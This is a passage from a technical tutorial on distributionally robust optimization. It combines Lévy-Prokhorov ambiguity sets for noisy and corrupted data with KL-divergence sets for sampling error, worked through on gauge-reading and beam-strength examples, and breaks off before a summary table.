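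Suppose the clean data have a variance of at most 1. The second explanation then requires α(1 − α)D² ≤ 1, so the two candidate means can differ by at most √(α/(1 − α)), which is 1/3 for α = 0.1. If D is too large to satisfy this inequality, the second explanation must be false, which gives the word "outlier" a meaning. If the clean data have lighter tails, with a bounded average fourth power, D can be at most of order α^(−1/4), and the gap between the means shrinks to order α^(3/4).

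Arguments of this kind show that no method can do better than the rates below, and Pittas and Pensia report polynomial-time algorithms that match them. These rates are in units of the clean data's standard deviation and leave out constant factors.

| Assumption on the clean data | Best error for the mean | α = 0.1 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance at most 1 in every direction | √α | 0.32 | 0.10 |
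| Variance exactly 1 in every direction, bounded fourth moments | α^(3/4) | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Variance exactly 1 in every direction, tails no heavier than normal | α√log(1/α) | 0.15 | 0.02 |

The share α must be below one half, since otherwise the false data could be mistaken for the clean data. Besides lighter tails, the two better rates require a known covariance, so that one can rescale the data to have variance 1 in every direction. A finite sample adds a term of about √(m/n) to the error, but the part due to corruption depends on neither m nor n.

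### When the remaining readings are slightly off

Noise in the uncorrupted readings can undermine these methods in three ways. An estimate can fall below the true loss, which makes its guarantee false. The method can lead to a bad decision. The proof can also stop applying, in which case we no longer know whether the method works.

Total variation DRO can lose its guarantee when every reading shifts, even slightly. As with the rounded gauge, such a shift can put the true distribution at total variation distance 1 from the observed one, and any ball around the observed distribution with a radius below 1 then excludes the true one.

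The estimate may still be high enough, but only by luck. On the gauge with α = 0.1, the estimate at x = 4 is 1.4, and rounding alone can't push the true loss above 1.3. With α = 0.05, the estimate is 0.8 + 0.05 × 6 = 1.1, and rounding alone can push the true loss above that. When rounding and one false reading occur together, as in the case with a true loss of 1.85, the estimate of 1.4 is too low even though α = 0.1 is the correct setting.

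Five of the ten true values in that case lie below 4 and five above it, so the forecast x = 4 still minimizes the average absolute error on the true values, and its excess risk is zero. That is enough for a forecaster who only needs to announce a number, but one who set aside money to cover the predicted loss would run short.

Noise is less of a problem for total variation sets when the data can take only a few values. If a gauge is exact nine times out of ten and off by one unit otherwise, the distribution of its readings is within total variation distance 0.1 of the true distribution. *Distributionally-Robust Optimization with Noisy Data for Discrete Uncertainties Using Total Variation Distance* (2023) treats problems with discrete outcomes and reduces the worst case over such a set to a convex problem. Noise is still a problem when it changes most of the readings.

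Trimming fails differently, because it can't remove an error that all the good readings share. Suppose the true value is always 4, nine good readings all show 4.5, and a tenth, corrupted reading shows 104. Trimming removes the 104 and returns 4.5, and it would still return 4.5 with ten thousand readings of the same kind. Because the clean data have no variance, a guarantee that accounts only for the corrupted fraction would give an error bound of zero, although the actual error is 0.5.

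However, no other method could reliably do better from these readings. Pittas and Pensia note that an error of order ρ is unavoidable, because noise can shift every point by ρ in the same direction. Whether the error matters depends on the loss. For a forecast scored by absolute error, the loss is 0.5. But suppose the readings are measured strengths of beams, and an engineer has to set a load limit x. A limit below the true strength z wastes capacity and gives a loss of z − x, while a limit above it causes a collapse and gives a loss of 100. After trimming, the best limit for the recorded strengths is 4.5, and every beam collapses. If the engineer averages the inflated loss over the trimmed record with ρ = 0.5, the best limit is 4, and no beam collapses. Trimming alone therefore leads to collapses that protection against noise would have prevented, even though the estimated strength is only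 0.5 too high.

The proof for filtering relies on a stability condition that limits the variance of the good points, but noise with a small average shift can make that variance arbitrarily large. In a simple example from Pittas and Pensia, n clean points have variance 1 in every direction. Noise moves one point by ρn/2 along a chosen direction and another by ρn/2 the opposite way. The average shift is exactly ρ and the mean stays the same, but the variance in that direction rises by about ρ²n/2.

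With ρ = 0.1 and a thousand points, the two moves are 50 units long and add about 5 to the variance. With a hundred thousand points, they are 5,000 units long and add about 500, so a longer record makes the violation worse. This can't happen if ρ limits each shift separately, as with rounding, because the standard deviation in any direction then rises by at most ρ.

A filter would probably still do well on this example. It would remove the two distant points as if they were false, and losing two points out of a thousand hardly affects the mean. The standard proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that all the good points together are stable. In many dimensions, the noise can also be spread over all the points and many directions, so that no small group of points obviously accounts for it. Pittas and Pensia prove that filtering still works with such noise, but they need a new argument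 to show that a large enough part of the shifted data remains stable.

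## One guarantee against noise and corruption together

On the record with both errors, protecting against noise alone gives an estimate of 1.3 at x = 4 and protecting against corruption alone gives 1.4, while the true loss may be 1.85. Enlarging one of the existing ambiguity sets until it covers both errors always restores the guarantee on a bounded range. But the enlarged set also includes distributions that the two errors could never have produced, and these raise the estimate.

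### Enlarging a set built for one error

As the rounding example showed, a total variation set needs a radius of 1, where it contains every distribution on the range and the estimate is 6. The ∞-Wasserstein set, which limits the longest move, does no better. It needs a radius of 8 because a displayed 2 may really have been a 10, and at that radius every reading can reach 10.

The ordinary Wasserstein set, which limits the average move, is a more serious candidate. The truth with a loss of 1.85 lies at a distance of (9 × 0.5 + 6)/10 = 1.05 from the record, and a radius of 1.05 gives an estimate of exactly 1.85 at x = 4. But the guarantee has to hold for every truth the two errors allow and for every forecast. Suppose the displayed 2 was really a 10 and the other nine true values are each 0.5 above their readings. The average shift is then

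(9 × 0.5 + 8)/10 = 1.25.

No way of moving the probability has a smaller average distance, because the mean also rises by 1.25 and the average distance can't be less than that rise. For the forecast x = 2, this truth has a loss of 3.25, and a radius of 1.05 would give an estimate of only 3.05. So the radius has to be 1.25, and the estimate at x = 4 becomes 0.8 + 1.25 = 2.05.

The extra 0.2 comes from distributions that don't belong in the set. With a total shift of 12.5 to spread over the ten readings, the 6 and one of the 5s can both move to 10 while the other 5 moves to 8.5. That makes three false readings, when at most one is possible. The excess is larger under squared error, because long moves add disproportionately more error. At x = 4 the enlarged set gives 10.35, whereas an estimate of 5.83 would be safe.

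*Distributionally-Robust Optimization with Noisy Data for Discrete Uncertainties Using Total Variation Distance* similarly argues, for noise alone, that methods that enlarge the set to absorb noise give useful solutions only when the noise is small.

A related weakness of the Wasserstein set is that the whole transport budget can go to one part of the range. *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Papagoudis and Boskos, 2026) addresses this by dividing the range into regions and limiting the transport out of each one separately. With rounding alone and the gauge divided at 3.5 and 4.5, the three low readings get a budget of 0.15, the four fours 0.2, and the three high readings 0.15. The total is still 0.5, but the set no longer includes a truth in which the 6 was really a 10 and one of the fives was really a 6. Finding the worst case still requires a search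 over multipliers on the transport budget, now with one per region.

Papagoudis and Boskos tested this on the placement of two fire stations, each responsible for part of a city. They drew 100 data sets of 100 incidents each and compared three regional budgets with a single one, setting both so that the allowed distributions included the true one about 70% of the time. The regional budgets led to a lower true cost in 93% of the trials for one station and 68% for the other. The setting was favorable because they tuned the budgets by simulation on a family of distributions that included the true one. They have not yet derived a finite-sample guarantee. The budgets were designed to account for sampling error. Within each region, they still limit the average distance, which allows a few long moves in place of many small ones.

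### Charging only for long moves

Rounding and false readings differ in how many readings they move far, which an average distance doesn't show. We can instead compare two distributions by the smallest share of probability that must move farther than ρ to turn the first into the second. Moves of at most ρ don't count, and all longer moves count equally, however long they are. The Lévy-Prokhorov set contains every distribution for which this share, starting from the recorded distribution, is at most α.

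For the truth with a loss of 1.85, the nine moves of 0.5 add nothing to the charge and the move from 4 to 10 adds 0.1. The charge can't be lower, since no reading lies within 0.5 of 10. The next table compares this charge with the Wasserstein distance for several possible truths.

| What the truth might be | Wasserstein distance | Charge at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Every true value lies 0.5 further from 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
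| One reading of 4 was really a 10 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Both of these errors at once (true loss 1.85) | 1.05 | 0.1 |
| The 2 was really a 10, and every other value is 0.5 higher | 1.25 | 0.1 |
| The 6 and one 5 were really 10, and the other 5 was really 8.5 | 1.25 | 0.3 |

The last two rows have the same Wasserstein distance, so a Wasserstein set includes both or neither. The Lévy-Prokhorov set with α = 0.1 includes the truth consistent with the two errors and excludes the one with three false readings.

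One can also build the set in two steps, first shifting all the probability by up to ρ and then moving a share α of it anywhere. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses this description to construct prediction sets, which a later section covers.

### The set contains exactly the possible truths

In *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions*, Bennouna and colleagues prove three results about this set. They start by assuming that each true value either receives noise of at most ρ or, with probability below α, is replaced by an arbitrary false value. The size of the noise, the choice of which values to corrupt and the false values may all depend on the true values and on one another, so someone who knows everything about the data could plan the errors. This model does not yet include sampling error.

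They first show that, given the distribution of the observed data, the Lévy-Prokhorov set contains every true distribution that could have produced it and no others. The boundary case, where the charge is exactly α, doesn't affect the worst loss.

The set contains every possible true distribution. Pairing each true value with the reading it produced gives one way to transport the observed distribution to the true one. A pair can be more than ρ apart only if its reading is corrupted. At most a share α of readings are corrupted, so the charge is at most α.

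Conversely, the set must contain only distributions that could be the true one. To check this for any distribution in the set, we can transport the observed data to it optimally, treating moves longer than ρ as false readings and shorter moves as noise. These errors are within the stated limits and turn the candidate distribution into the observed data, so the data cannot rule it out. The enlarged Wasserstein set fails this half of the test because no permitted errors lead from three false values to the record.

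The guarantee follows at once, because the set contains the true distribution.

In a short record, limiting the share of false readings is slightly different from limiting the probability that each reading is false. If each of ten readings has a 10% chance of being false, two or more will be false about 26% of the time. The result assumes a long record, where this difference disappears. For the gauge, we take α = 0.1 to mean that at most one of the ten readings is false.

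The same set also covers errors in new cases. Moving a case from one value to another counts the same as moving it back, so if the record is exact but every new case may shift by up to ρ and a share α of new cases may be anything, the distribution of new cases is also in the set. If errors of this size affect both the record and the new cases, the limits double to 2ρ and 2α, because a combined move can exceed 2ρ only if one of its two parts exceeds ρ. The estimate for the gauge would then be 2.8.

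### No smaller estimate is safe

The second result is that any other predictor with the same guarantee gives an estimate at least as high, for every decision and every observed distribution. Bennouna and colleagues call this *efficient robustness*, and it follows almost directly from the first result.

Suppose another predictor returned 1.84 for the forecast x = 4. The true distribution could have a loss of 1.85 and still produce the same ten readings. The predictor's estimate depends only on the readings, so it would still be 1.84, which is too low. The same argument applies to every distribution in the set, so a valid estimate must be at least as high as the largest loss under any of them. The enlarged Wasserstein set also meets the guarantee, but its estimate of 2.05 is higher than necessary.

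The result holds only for forecasters who know nothing beyond ρ, α and the range. Someone who also knows that the noise is independent with mean zero, or that the clean data have a limited variance, can rule out some of the distributions in the set and may get a lower valid estimate. Researchers who discount outliers make assumptions like the one about variance, as a later section describes.

The guarantee is also about estimates of the loss, and the decision with the lowest estimate may not have the lowest true loss. The earlier example of a record with nine fours and a false 10 showed this for corruption alone, and adding noise protection does not change it.

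### A formula for the worst case

A maximum over infinitely many distributions sounds hard to compute. The third result reduces it to sorting a list:

worst average loss = (1 − α) × CVaR of the inflated loss + α × largest possible loss.

As before, CVaR is the average over the worst 1 − α fraction of cases. This is the total variation formula with the inflated loss in place of the plain loss.

To see why the formula holds, let an adversary move a share a of the probability farther than ρ, where a is at most α. This share contributes at most a times the largest possible loss. The rest moves by at most ρ, so each part of it contributes at most its inflated loss. The total is highest when the adversary moves the readings with the lowest inflated losses farther than ρ and keeps the share 1 − a with the highest inflated losses within ρ. Raising a never lowers this total, because it replaces inflated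 losses with the largest possible loss. The adversary therefore chooses a = α, which turns the bound into the formula. These moves reach the bound exactly.

For the gauge at x = 4, with ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Add 0.5 to each of the ten losses. The inflated losses are 2.5, 1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 2.5, which sum to 13.
2. Drop the lowest one, 0.5, which leaves 12.5.
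3. Add the largest possible loss, which is 6 for a true value of 10. The sum is 18.5.
4. Divide by 10 to get 1.85.

The truth constructed at the start has this same loss, so it was one of the worst possible. In the formula, the CVaR is 12.5/9 ≈ 1.39, which gives 0.9 × 1.39 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.85.

When αn is a whole number, as it is here, Bennouna and colleagues show that the same number is also the highest average loss an adversary can produce in an actual record by shifting every reading by up to ρ and replacing αn of them, so the adversary gains nothing by splitting a reading's probability between destinations. If αn is not whole, the formula splits one reading. With α = 0.15, it replaces one and a half of the ten readings and gives about 2.13, somewhat more than is needed to cover a record with one false reading.

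The sorting has to use inflated losses, because a calculation that first replaced the readings with the lowest plain losses and then inflated the rest could come out too low. In the example of the engineer who sets a load limit for beams, a limit below the true strength wastes capacity, and a limit above it causes a collapse with a loss of 100. At a limit of 4, a beam measured at 4.2 has a loss of 0.2, and one measured at 5 has a loss of 1. With ρ = 0.5, the weaker beam may really have a strength of 3.7, so its inflated loss is 100, while the stronger beam's is only 1.5. The adversary therefore replaces the stronger beam, although its plain loss is higher.

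### Why the two surcharges overlap

At x = 4, noise protection alone adds 0.5 to the plain average of 0.8, and corruption protection alone adds 0.6. Adding both to the average gives 1.9, slightly more than the joint estimate of 1.85. The separate noise calculation adds 0.5 to all ten readings, but one of them is the false reading, which is already at the far end of the range, so an extra half-unit of noise can't make it any worse. That reading's share of the noise addition is 0.5/10 = 0.05, which accounts for the difference.

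The separate surcharges add up to at least the joint surcharge, because the difference is the amount that inflation adds to the lowest-loss share α, which can't be negative. When the loss changes gradually, the difference is small and adding the surcharges is a reasonable shortcut. But the sum can exceed the largest possible loss if the loss jumps suddenly. For example, if every beam measures 4.5 and the limit is also 4.5, noise protection alone adds 100 to a plain loss of 0, and corruption protection with α = 0.1 adds 10. The sum is 110, although no beam can lose more than 100. The joint formula gives 100. Running two separate defences on the same data, rather than just adding their estimated surcharges, raises other problems, which the section on tests covers.

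The following table gives the estimates for several forecasts, including those from the enlarged Wasserstein set.

| Forecast x | Plain average | Noise only | Corruption only | Joint | Wasserstein, radius 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.35 | 2.45 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.85 | 2.05 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.15 | 2.45 |

The Wasserstein estimate matches the joint estimate at x = 2, the forecast that required a radius of 1.25, and is too high at the others. A forecast of 4 is still the best choice in every column. With absolute error, noise adds 0.45 to the corruption-only estimate at every forecast, so the noise doesn't change the ranking.

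### Familiar methods as special cases

Setting α = 0 forbids every move longer than ρ, and the formula reduces to the average inflated loss, which is the objective of adversarial training. Setting ρ = 0 counts every move, however short, so the distance between distributions becomes total variation and the formula becomes the earlier one for corruption alone. Setting both to zero allows only the empirical distribution, so the estimate is the ordinary average loss.

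The general formula is not much harder to use than these special cases. CVaR is the result of a minimization over one number τ, so the joint estimate equals

the minimum over τ of (1 − α)τ + the average of max(ℓ_ρ(x, zᵢ) − τ, 0) + α × largest possible loss.

As with corruption alone, a computer can search for x and τ together. At x = 4 the best τ is 0.5, and the three terms are 0.45, 0.8 and 0.6, which again add up to 1.85. Bennouna and colleagues conclude that the joint problem is no harder than the noise-only one, provided one can compute the inflated loss.

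Linear regression shows what the combination looks like in practice. Let the error be absolute, let β be the list of coefficients, and suppose that noise may shift the inputs of each data point by a distance of up to ρ but leaves the outputs alone. The inflated loss is then the size of the residual plus ρ‖β‖₂. For the largest possible loss, Bennouna and colleagues assume that no true data point lies farther than some larger distance ρ′ from an observed one with the same output. Substituting both into the formula gives

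(1 − α) × CVaR of the absolute residuals + α × largest absolute residual + [(1 − α)ρ + αρ′] × ‖β‖₂.

Protecting against noise alone adds a penalty of ρ‖β‖₂ to the average residual. Protecting against corruption as well puts more weight on the largest residuals and increases the penalty. With ρ = 0.5, ρ′ = 10 and α = 0.1, the penalty weight rises from 0.5 to 1.45, and most of it comes from the one case in ten that may be false. This version requires outputs to match observed ones, so it does not protect against false outputs that hide values never seen in the data.

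Applied to classification, the approach leads to two methods that were already in wide use. A *support vector machine* separates two classes with a straight boundary, chosen to leave a wide margin on either side. Protecting such a classifier against noise in the inputs yields almost exactly the standard "soft-margin" version from 1995. Adding protection against a corrupted fraction of the data, and treating the largest possible loss as the same for every classifier, yields the ν-support vector machine, a variant from 2000. Neither method began as a defence against bad data, so the equivalence gives a new reason to use them, as it did for the Lasso.

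### From Prokhorov's distance to an exact formula

The mathematics is much older than its use in robust decisions. Yuri Prokhorov defined the distance in 1956 for the study of limits of random processes, with a single number r in both roles. The distance between distributions P and Q is the smallest r such that, for every event B,

P(B) ≤ Q(all points within r of B) + r.

Mathematicians value Prokhorov's distance because it matches the usual definition of distributions approaching a limit. It shrinks to zero exactly when the average of every bounded continuous function approaches that function's average under the limit. If a gauge rounds more and more finely, for example, the distribution of its readings approaches that of the true values in Prokhorov's distance. But the total variation distance between the two can stay at 1 throughout, because nearly every reading is still slightly off.

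The definition uses events rather than transport, and Volker Strassen connected the two in 1965. Kuhn and colleagues prove the connection using *duality*, which replaces the search for the transport with the smallest charge with a search for the largest lower bound on that charge. Each event B provides a lower bound. If the probability of B under the truth exceeds the probability that the record places within ρ of B, the shortfall must come from farther away and is therefore charged. Strassen's theorem implies that the largest shortfall over all events equals the smallest charge. In the case with both errors, take B to be the value 10. Its probability under the truth is 0.1, and the record has nothing within 0.5 of it, so the shortfall of 0.1 is the whole charge. Kuhn and colleagues also point out that the theorem shows the distance is symmetric, which is unclear from the definition with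 events.

*Ambiguous chance constrained problems and robust optimization* (Erdoğan and Iyengar, 2006) brought these sets into optimization. It studies *chance constraints*, requirements that must hold with at least a given probability, when the distribution is known only to lie within a certain Prokhorov distance of a central one. Its approximate solution method draws samples from the central distribution and requires the constraint to hold at every point near each sample. Bennouna and colleagues describe their own formula as the first exact and tractable reformulation for sets of this kind.

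Using separate numbers for the two roles of r also makes a practical difference. With both errors present, the original distance between the gauge's record and the truth is 0.5, because at any smaller r every move would count as long. A set of radius 0.5 allows half of the readings to be false, and the estimate at x = 4 rises to 3.95. The single number also depends on the units. If the readings were in millimeters instead of centimeters, the rounding error would be 5, and a radius that covered it would allow every reading to be false. With separate numbers, ρ is a length and α is a share, so changing units affects only ρ.

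### What the formula needs

As with corruption alone, the estimate grows with the largest possible loss and is infinite if the loss is unbounded. By the second result, every other predictor with the same guarantee would also have to return infinity in that case.

Practitioners often have no natural limit on the possible values, so they take one from the data. In their applications, Bennouna and colleagues let the possible values be the observed ones plus a margin. With a margin of 0.5, the largest loss for the gauge at x = 4 would be 2.5, and the joint estimate would fall to 1.5. That estimate is valid only if the false reading did not replace a true value like 10, which cannot be checked from the record.

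An extreme loss can dominate the decision as well as the estimate. Suppose every beam in a long record measures 4.5 and strengths may lie anywhere from 0 to 10. With ρ = 0.5, noise protection sets the load limit at 4. Now let α be 0.1. At a limit of 4, the joint estimate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9, because a tenth of the beams may have no strength at all. At a limit of 0, nothing can collapse, and the estimate is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 5.5. The joint method therefore recommends putting no load on any beam. It recommends a limit of 4 only if α is below about 0.043. With α still at 0.1, an engineer who knew that every beam had a strength of at least 2 would get a limit of 2 and an estimate of 3.5, so knowing a little about the range can help more than a long record. If the largest possible loss is the same for every decision, it raises all the estimates equally and doesn't affect the choice.

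The two limits also have to be right. On the gauge, each further false reading replaces an inflated loss of 0.5 with a loss of 6, so two false readings can bring the true loss to 2.4, but a forecaster who had allowed for only one would still report 1.85. Underestimating the noise does less harm here, since the worst loss is 1.94 if ρ is really 0.6.

Finally, the guarantee requires computing both maxima, the inflated loss at each data point and the largest loss over the whole range. For linear models with bounded inputs, a short formula gives both. For a neural network, a gradient search may stop below the true maximum, as in adversarial training, and the estimate then loses its guarantee even if ρ and α are correct.

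The analysis so far assumes enough readings to ignore sampling error, but ten are too few. Suppose the value 10 has a probability of 0.2, and the other nine true values from the case with both errors share the remaining 0.8 equally. The forecast x = 4 then has a loss of 2.31. Ten draws from this distribution would include at most one 10 about 38% of the time, and knowing exactly how noise and corruption changed such a sample would not make up for the missing tens.

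## Adding protection against the error of a finite sample

The joint estimate of 1.85 does not account for the number of readings. To include sampling error, suppose the gauge has produced a hundred readings in the same proportions as before: ten 2s, twenty 3s, forty 4s, twenty 5s and ten 6s. The plain average loss at x = 4 is still 0.8. We first assume that every reading is exact, so the only uncertainty is how far the true distribution differs from these frequencies.

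### Guarding clean data with KL divergence

*KL-based DRO* considers every distribution P on the range for which the KL divergence of the record from P is at most r. The estimate is the largest average loss under any of these distributions.

To see what r does, suppose all hundred readings had been 4, so that the forecast x = 4 had no loss on the record. With r = 0.05, the set contains every distribution that gives the value 4 a probability of at least e^(−0.05), or 95.1%. The other 4.9% could all be on the value 10, which never appears in the record, so the estimate is 0.049 × 6 = 0.29. Under that distribution, the chance of drawing a hundred 4s in a row would be e^(−5), or about 0.7%. The set excludes any distribution that would make this record less likely than e^(−rn).

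For the actual record, the estimate at x = 4 is 1.11. The worst distribution lowers the probability of a 4 from 40% to 33%, raises the combined probability of a 2 or a 6 from 20% to 24%, and gives 4% to the unseen value 10. The set excludes the earlier candidate, with a loss of 1.2, in which the values 2 to 6 are equally likely. That candidate made the ten-reading record a quarter as probable as the record's own frequencies did. For a hundred readings, the ratio is about one in a million.

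With only ten readings, r would have to be 0.5 to give the same e^(−5), and the estimate would be 2.88.

*From Data to Decisions* (Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2017) shows that for small r, the amount added to the plain average is proportional to √r times the standard deviation of the losses on the record. Some records are therefore more informative than others of the same length. For the gauge, the standard deviation is 0.75, so at r = 0.05 the approximation 0.8 + √(2r) × 0.75 gives 1.04. The exact estimate is higher because the worst case also includes the value 10, which is not in the record.

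### Why no valid estimate is lower

Large-deviation theory studies how fast the probabilities of unlikely events shrink as data accumulate. Its central result here is *Sanov's theorem*. If n independent values come from a distribution P, the probability that their frequencies fall in a given set of unusual frequencies shrinks roughly like e^(−nD), where D is the smallest KL divergence of any member of that set from P.

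As with any ambiguity set, all the estimates are valid if the set contains the true distribution. This set fails to contain it only when the record's divergence from the true distribution exceeds r. By Sanov's theorem, the probability of this falls at least as fast as e^(−rn).

Van Parys and colleagues also prove that no other predictor with this guarantee ever gives a lower estimate. Suppose another predictor returned 1.05 for x = 4 on the gauge's record. Some distribution with a loss above 1.05 lies strictly inside the KL set, at a divergence r′ below 0.05. If that distribution is the truth, records very close to this one occur with probability about e^(−r′n). The other predictor's estimate changes continuously with the record, so it is too low on those records too. Its failure probability therefore falls more slowly than e^(−rn), so it doesn't have the guarantee.

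The proof assumes that the data can take only d different values. It also shows that the failure probability for a finite sample is at most (n + 1)^d × e^(−rn). For a gauge that shows only the whole numbers from 0 to 10, d is 11, and with r = 0.05 this bound stays above 1 until n reaches about 1,630. The optimality result concerns how fast the failure probability declines in very long records, and it doesn't imply that 1.11 is the smallest safe number for exactly a hundred readings.

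Much of the earlier literature used the divergence in the other direction, which rules out values that don't appear in the record. For a record of a hundred 4s, the estimate is then 0 for every r, even though a value with a probability of 4.9% could easily be missing from a somewhat shorter record.

KL-based DRO is also best only if the failure probability has to fall exponentially as the sample grows. Bennouna and Van Parys (2021) work out the other cases in *Learning and Decision-Making with Data*. If the probability can fall more slowly, for example in proportion to 1/n, the best estimate is the average loss plus a multiple of the standard deviation of the losses. If it has to fall faster than exponentially, the best estimate is the largest possible loss, which is 6 for the gauge. This is because any distribution that gives some probability to every reading in a record will produce that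 record with a probability that falls only exponentially, so no record can rule out that distribution fast enough.

### What a slight shift does to the divergence

Few gauges could distinguish a uniform distribution between 3 and 5 from one between 3.01 and 5.01. But the second gives no probability to values below 3.01, so the divergence of the first from the second is infinite.

As in the earlier case of normal noise, a continuous true distribution gives zero probability to the exact readings in a record, so no KL set around the record can contain it. With clean data this does little harm, because the estimate still exceeds the true loss with high probability, as Bennouna and colleagues note in *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions*.

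With noisy data, the KL-based estimate can fall below the true loss. In the earlier example, the gauge shows only 4s while half the true values are 3.5 and half are 4.5. The true loss at x = 4 is 0.5, but the estimate is only the 0.29 found above. More data make the gap wider, because a longer record allows a smaller r for the same failure probability, so the estimate falls toward 0 while the true loss stays at 0.5.

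### Noise protection can increase overfitting

Protecting a neural network against noise can make it more vulnerable to sampling error. Adversarial training, which averages the inflated loss over the record, tends to overfit more than ordinary training. Rice, Wong and Kolter documented this effect, now called *robust overfitting*, in image classifiers in 2020.

In *Certified Robust Neural Networks*, Bennouna and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation. Define the *overfitting gap* as the expected loss of a fitted model on new data minus its expected loss on the data used to fit it. For adversarial training, both are inflated losses. Their 2023 theorem is

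gap of adversarial training = ordinary gap on the altered data + adversary shift, where the adversary shift is never negative.

The two terms come from comparing two noise-protected models, A and B, each fit to its own independent sample. First, an adversary alters sample B to raise model A's loss as much as possible. Sample B is new data for model A, so this loss is typical of a protected model under attack on new data. Next, the adversary targets model B instead. Model A's loss on sample B can only fall, because the alterations no longer target it, and the expected size of this fall is the adversary shift. Finally, model B replaces model A on the same altered data. The loss falls again, because model B is the best fit to those data, and this second fall is the ordinary gap. The result is the loss of a protected model on its own training data, so the two falls add up to the whole gap.

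The adversary shift measures how much a model depends on the particular alterations used to train it. Fitting the model to another sample would have produced different alterations.

The last step assumes that model B is the best ordinary fit to the data altered against it, and that those alterations are the worst ones for model B. Such a pair is a *saddle point*. One exists for convex losses, as in logistic regression, but neural networks need not have one. Bennouna and colleagues cite work from 2021 suggesting that networks may meet the condition approximately. The theorem therefore suggests a mechanism for robust overfitting in the networks where people observed it, but doesn't prove that the mechanism operates there.

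The theorem also compares adversarial training with ordinary training on the *altered* data, so it doesn't imply that the gap is always larger than with ordinary training on the original data. On the gauge with absolute error, noise protection adds exactly 0.5 to the loss of every forecast, on both old and new readings, so the gap doesn't change. With squared error, protection makes the losses more variable. Their standard deviation at x = 4 rises from 1.47 to 2.19, so an average over a hundred readings becomes about 50% more uncertain.

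### A KL set around every possible clean sample

The observed record is the product of two steps. Sampling produced a clean record whose frequencies differ from the truth by chance, and then noise and corruption changed that record. In *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions*, Bennouna and colleagues undo these steps in reverse order. The Lévy-Prokhorov set contains every clean record that the errors could have turned into the observed one. Around each of these they place a KL set of the truths that could plausibly have produced it. A distribution P therefore belongs to the combined set if some distribution Q meets two conditions:

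- Q lies in the Lévy-Prokhorov set around the record, with limits ρ and α.
- The KL divergence of Q from P is at most r.

The *holistic robust* predictor returns the worst average loss over this combined set. Setting r = 0 gives the joint estimate for noise and corruption, and setting ρ = α = 0 gives KL-based DRO.

The previous section ended with a true distribution that the joint estimate could not cover, where the value 10 has a probability of 0.2 and the loss at x = 4 is 2.31. Suppose Q is the distribution of the ten true values from the case with both errors, where 10 has a probability of 0.1. The divergence of Q from the true distribution is 0.037, so the combined set with r = 0.05 includes the true distribution.

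The combined set can also contain a continuous true distribution, which a KL set alone never could, even with clean data. A small allowance for movement lets Q spread each reading over a short interval, so its divergence from the true distribution can be finite.

### Computing the estimate

The worst case over the combined set again comes down to finitely many numbers. For each distinct reading k, the adversary chooses

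- sₖ, the share of the record at that reading to treat as false,
- qₖ, the share that remains in the clean record, so that qₖ + sₖ equals the reading's observed frequency, and
- pₖ, the true probability of the corresponding outcome.

The adversary also chooses q₀ and p₀, the clean share and the true probability of the single worst outcome in the range. The p's add up to 1, as do the q's, the s's add up to at most α, and the sum of q log(q/p) over all outcomes is at most r. Subject to these limits, the adversary maximizes

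p₀ × largest possible loss + the sum of pₖ × inflated loss at reading k.

This is a convex program, and standard software can solve it. For the gauge's five distinct readings it has 17 variables.

There is a shorter way for a single decision. The KL-based estimate never falls when a loss in the record rises. The clean record that is worst for the average loss, which the sorting procedure of the previous section finds, is therefore also the worst starting point for the KL step. Once that record is known, the estimate is

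the minimum over t of t − e^(−r) × G(t),

where t is at least the largest possible loss and G(t) is the geometric mean of t minus each loss in the worst clean record. For the gauge at x = 4:

1. The worst clean record has a loss of 0.5 in 30% of cases, 1.5 in 40%, 2.5 in 20% and 6 in 10%. The average is the familiar 1.85.
2. The minimum lies near t = 9.1. There the differences are 8.6, 7.6, 6.6 and 3.1, and their geometric mean, weighted by these shares, is 7.01.
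3. Multiplying by e^(−0.05) gives 6.67, and 9.1 − 6.67 = 2.43.

In the distribution that gives this number, the value 10 has a probability of 21%, compared with 10% in the worst clean record. The forecast x = 4 still has the lowest estimate.

Choosing a decision x requires minimizing a quantity that is itself a maximum. Bennouna and colleagues therefore convert the program into a single minimization over x and a few auxiliary variables. This minimization is convex if the loss is convex in x. As with noise protection alone, the main requirement is that one can compute the inflated loss. For neural networks, they turn the program into a training algorithm, which the section on tests describes.

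### The guarantee

Suppose that the noise stays strictly below ρ and the corrupted share strictly below α. Bennouna and colleagues then prove that

the probability that the estimate is too low for any decision at all is at most e^(−rn + constant).

They also prove a matching optimality result for corruption in the record and noise in the new cases. Any predictor whose failure probability falls at rate r against every such adversary gives an estimate at least as high as theirs, for every decision and every record. The proof is similar to the one for clean data. If another predictor gives a lower estimate on some record, then some true distribution has a loss above that estimate and can produce a suitable clean sample with probability above e^(−rn). An adversary can then turn that sample into the record.

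As before, the result concerns the rate in long records and forecasters who know nothing beyond the three limits.

### Whether the adversary sees the sample

The errors considered so far occur after sampling, so an adversary can look at the sample before choosing which readings to falsify. Computer scientists call such an adversary *adaptive*. An attacker who edits a finished data set is one example. An *oblivious* adversary must corrupt the source before the sample is drawn from it. An example is a form that garbles one kind of answer in a tenth of all cases, regardless of who fills it in.

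For an oblivious adversary, Bennouna and colleagues reverse the order of the two sets. The KL set around the record contains the corrupted distributions that could plausibly have produced it, and a Lévy-Prokhorov set around each of those contains the clean distributions that could have been corrupted into it. In the gauge example, the estimate at x = 4 falls from 2.43 to 2.14.

The truth in which 10 has a probability of 0.2 shows why the order matters. A hundred draws from it contain ten or fewer 10s about 0.6% of the time. An adaptive adversary can then falsify all of them, leaving no 10 in the record. An oblivious adversary can hide only half of the 10s at the source, because its limit is a tenth of the distribution. Each reading still has a 10% chance of being a 10, so a hundred readings without one occur about once in 38,000 records. A record without 10s is therefore much stronger evidence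 against this truth if the adversary is oblivious.

The next table gives all the estimates for x = 4, with ρ = 0.5, α = 0.1 and r = 0.05.

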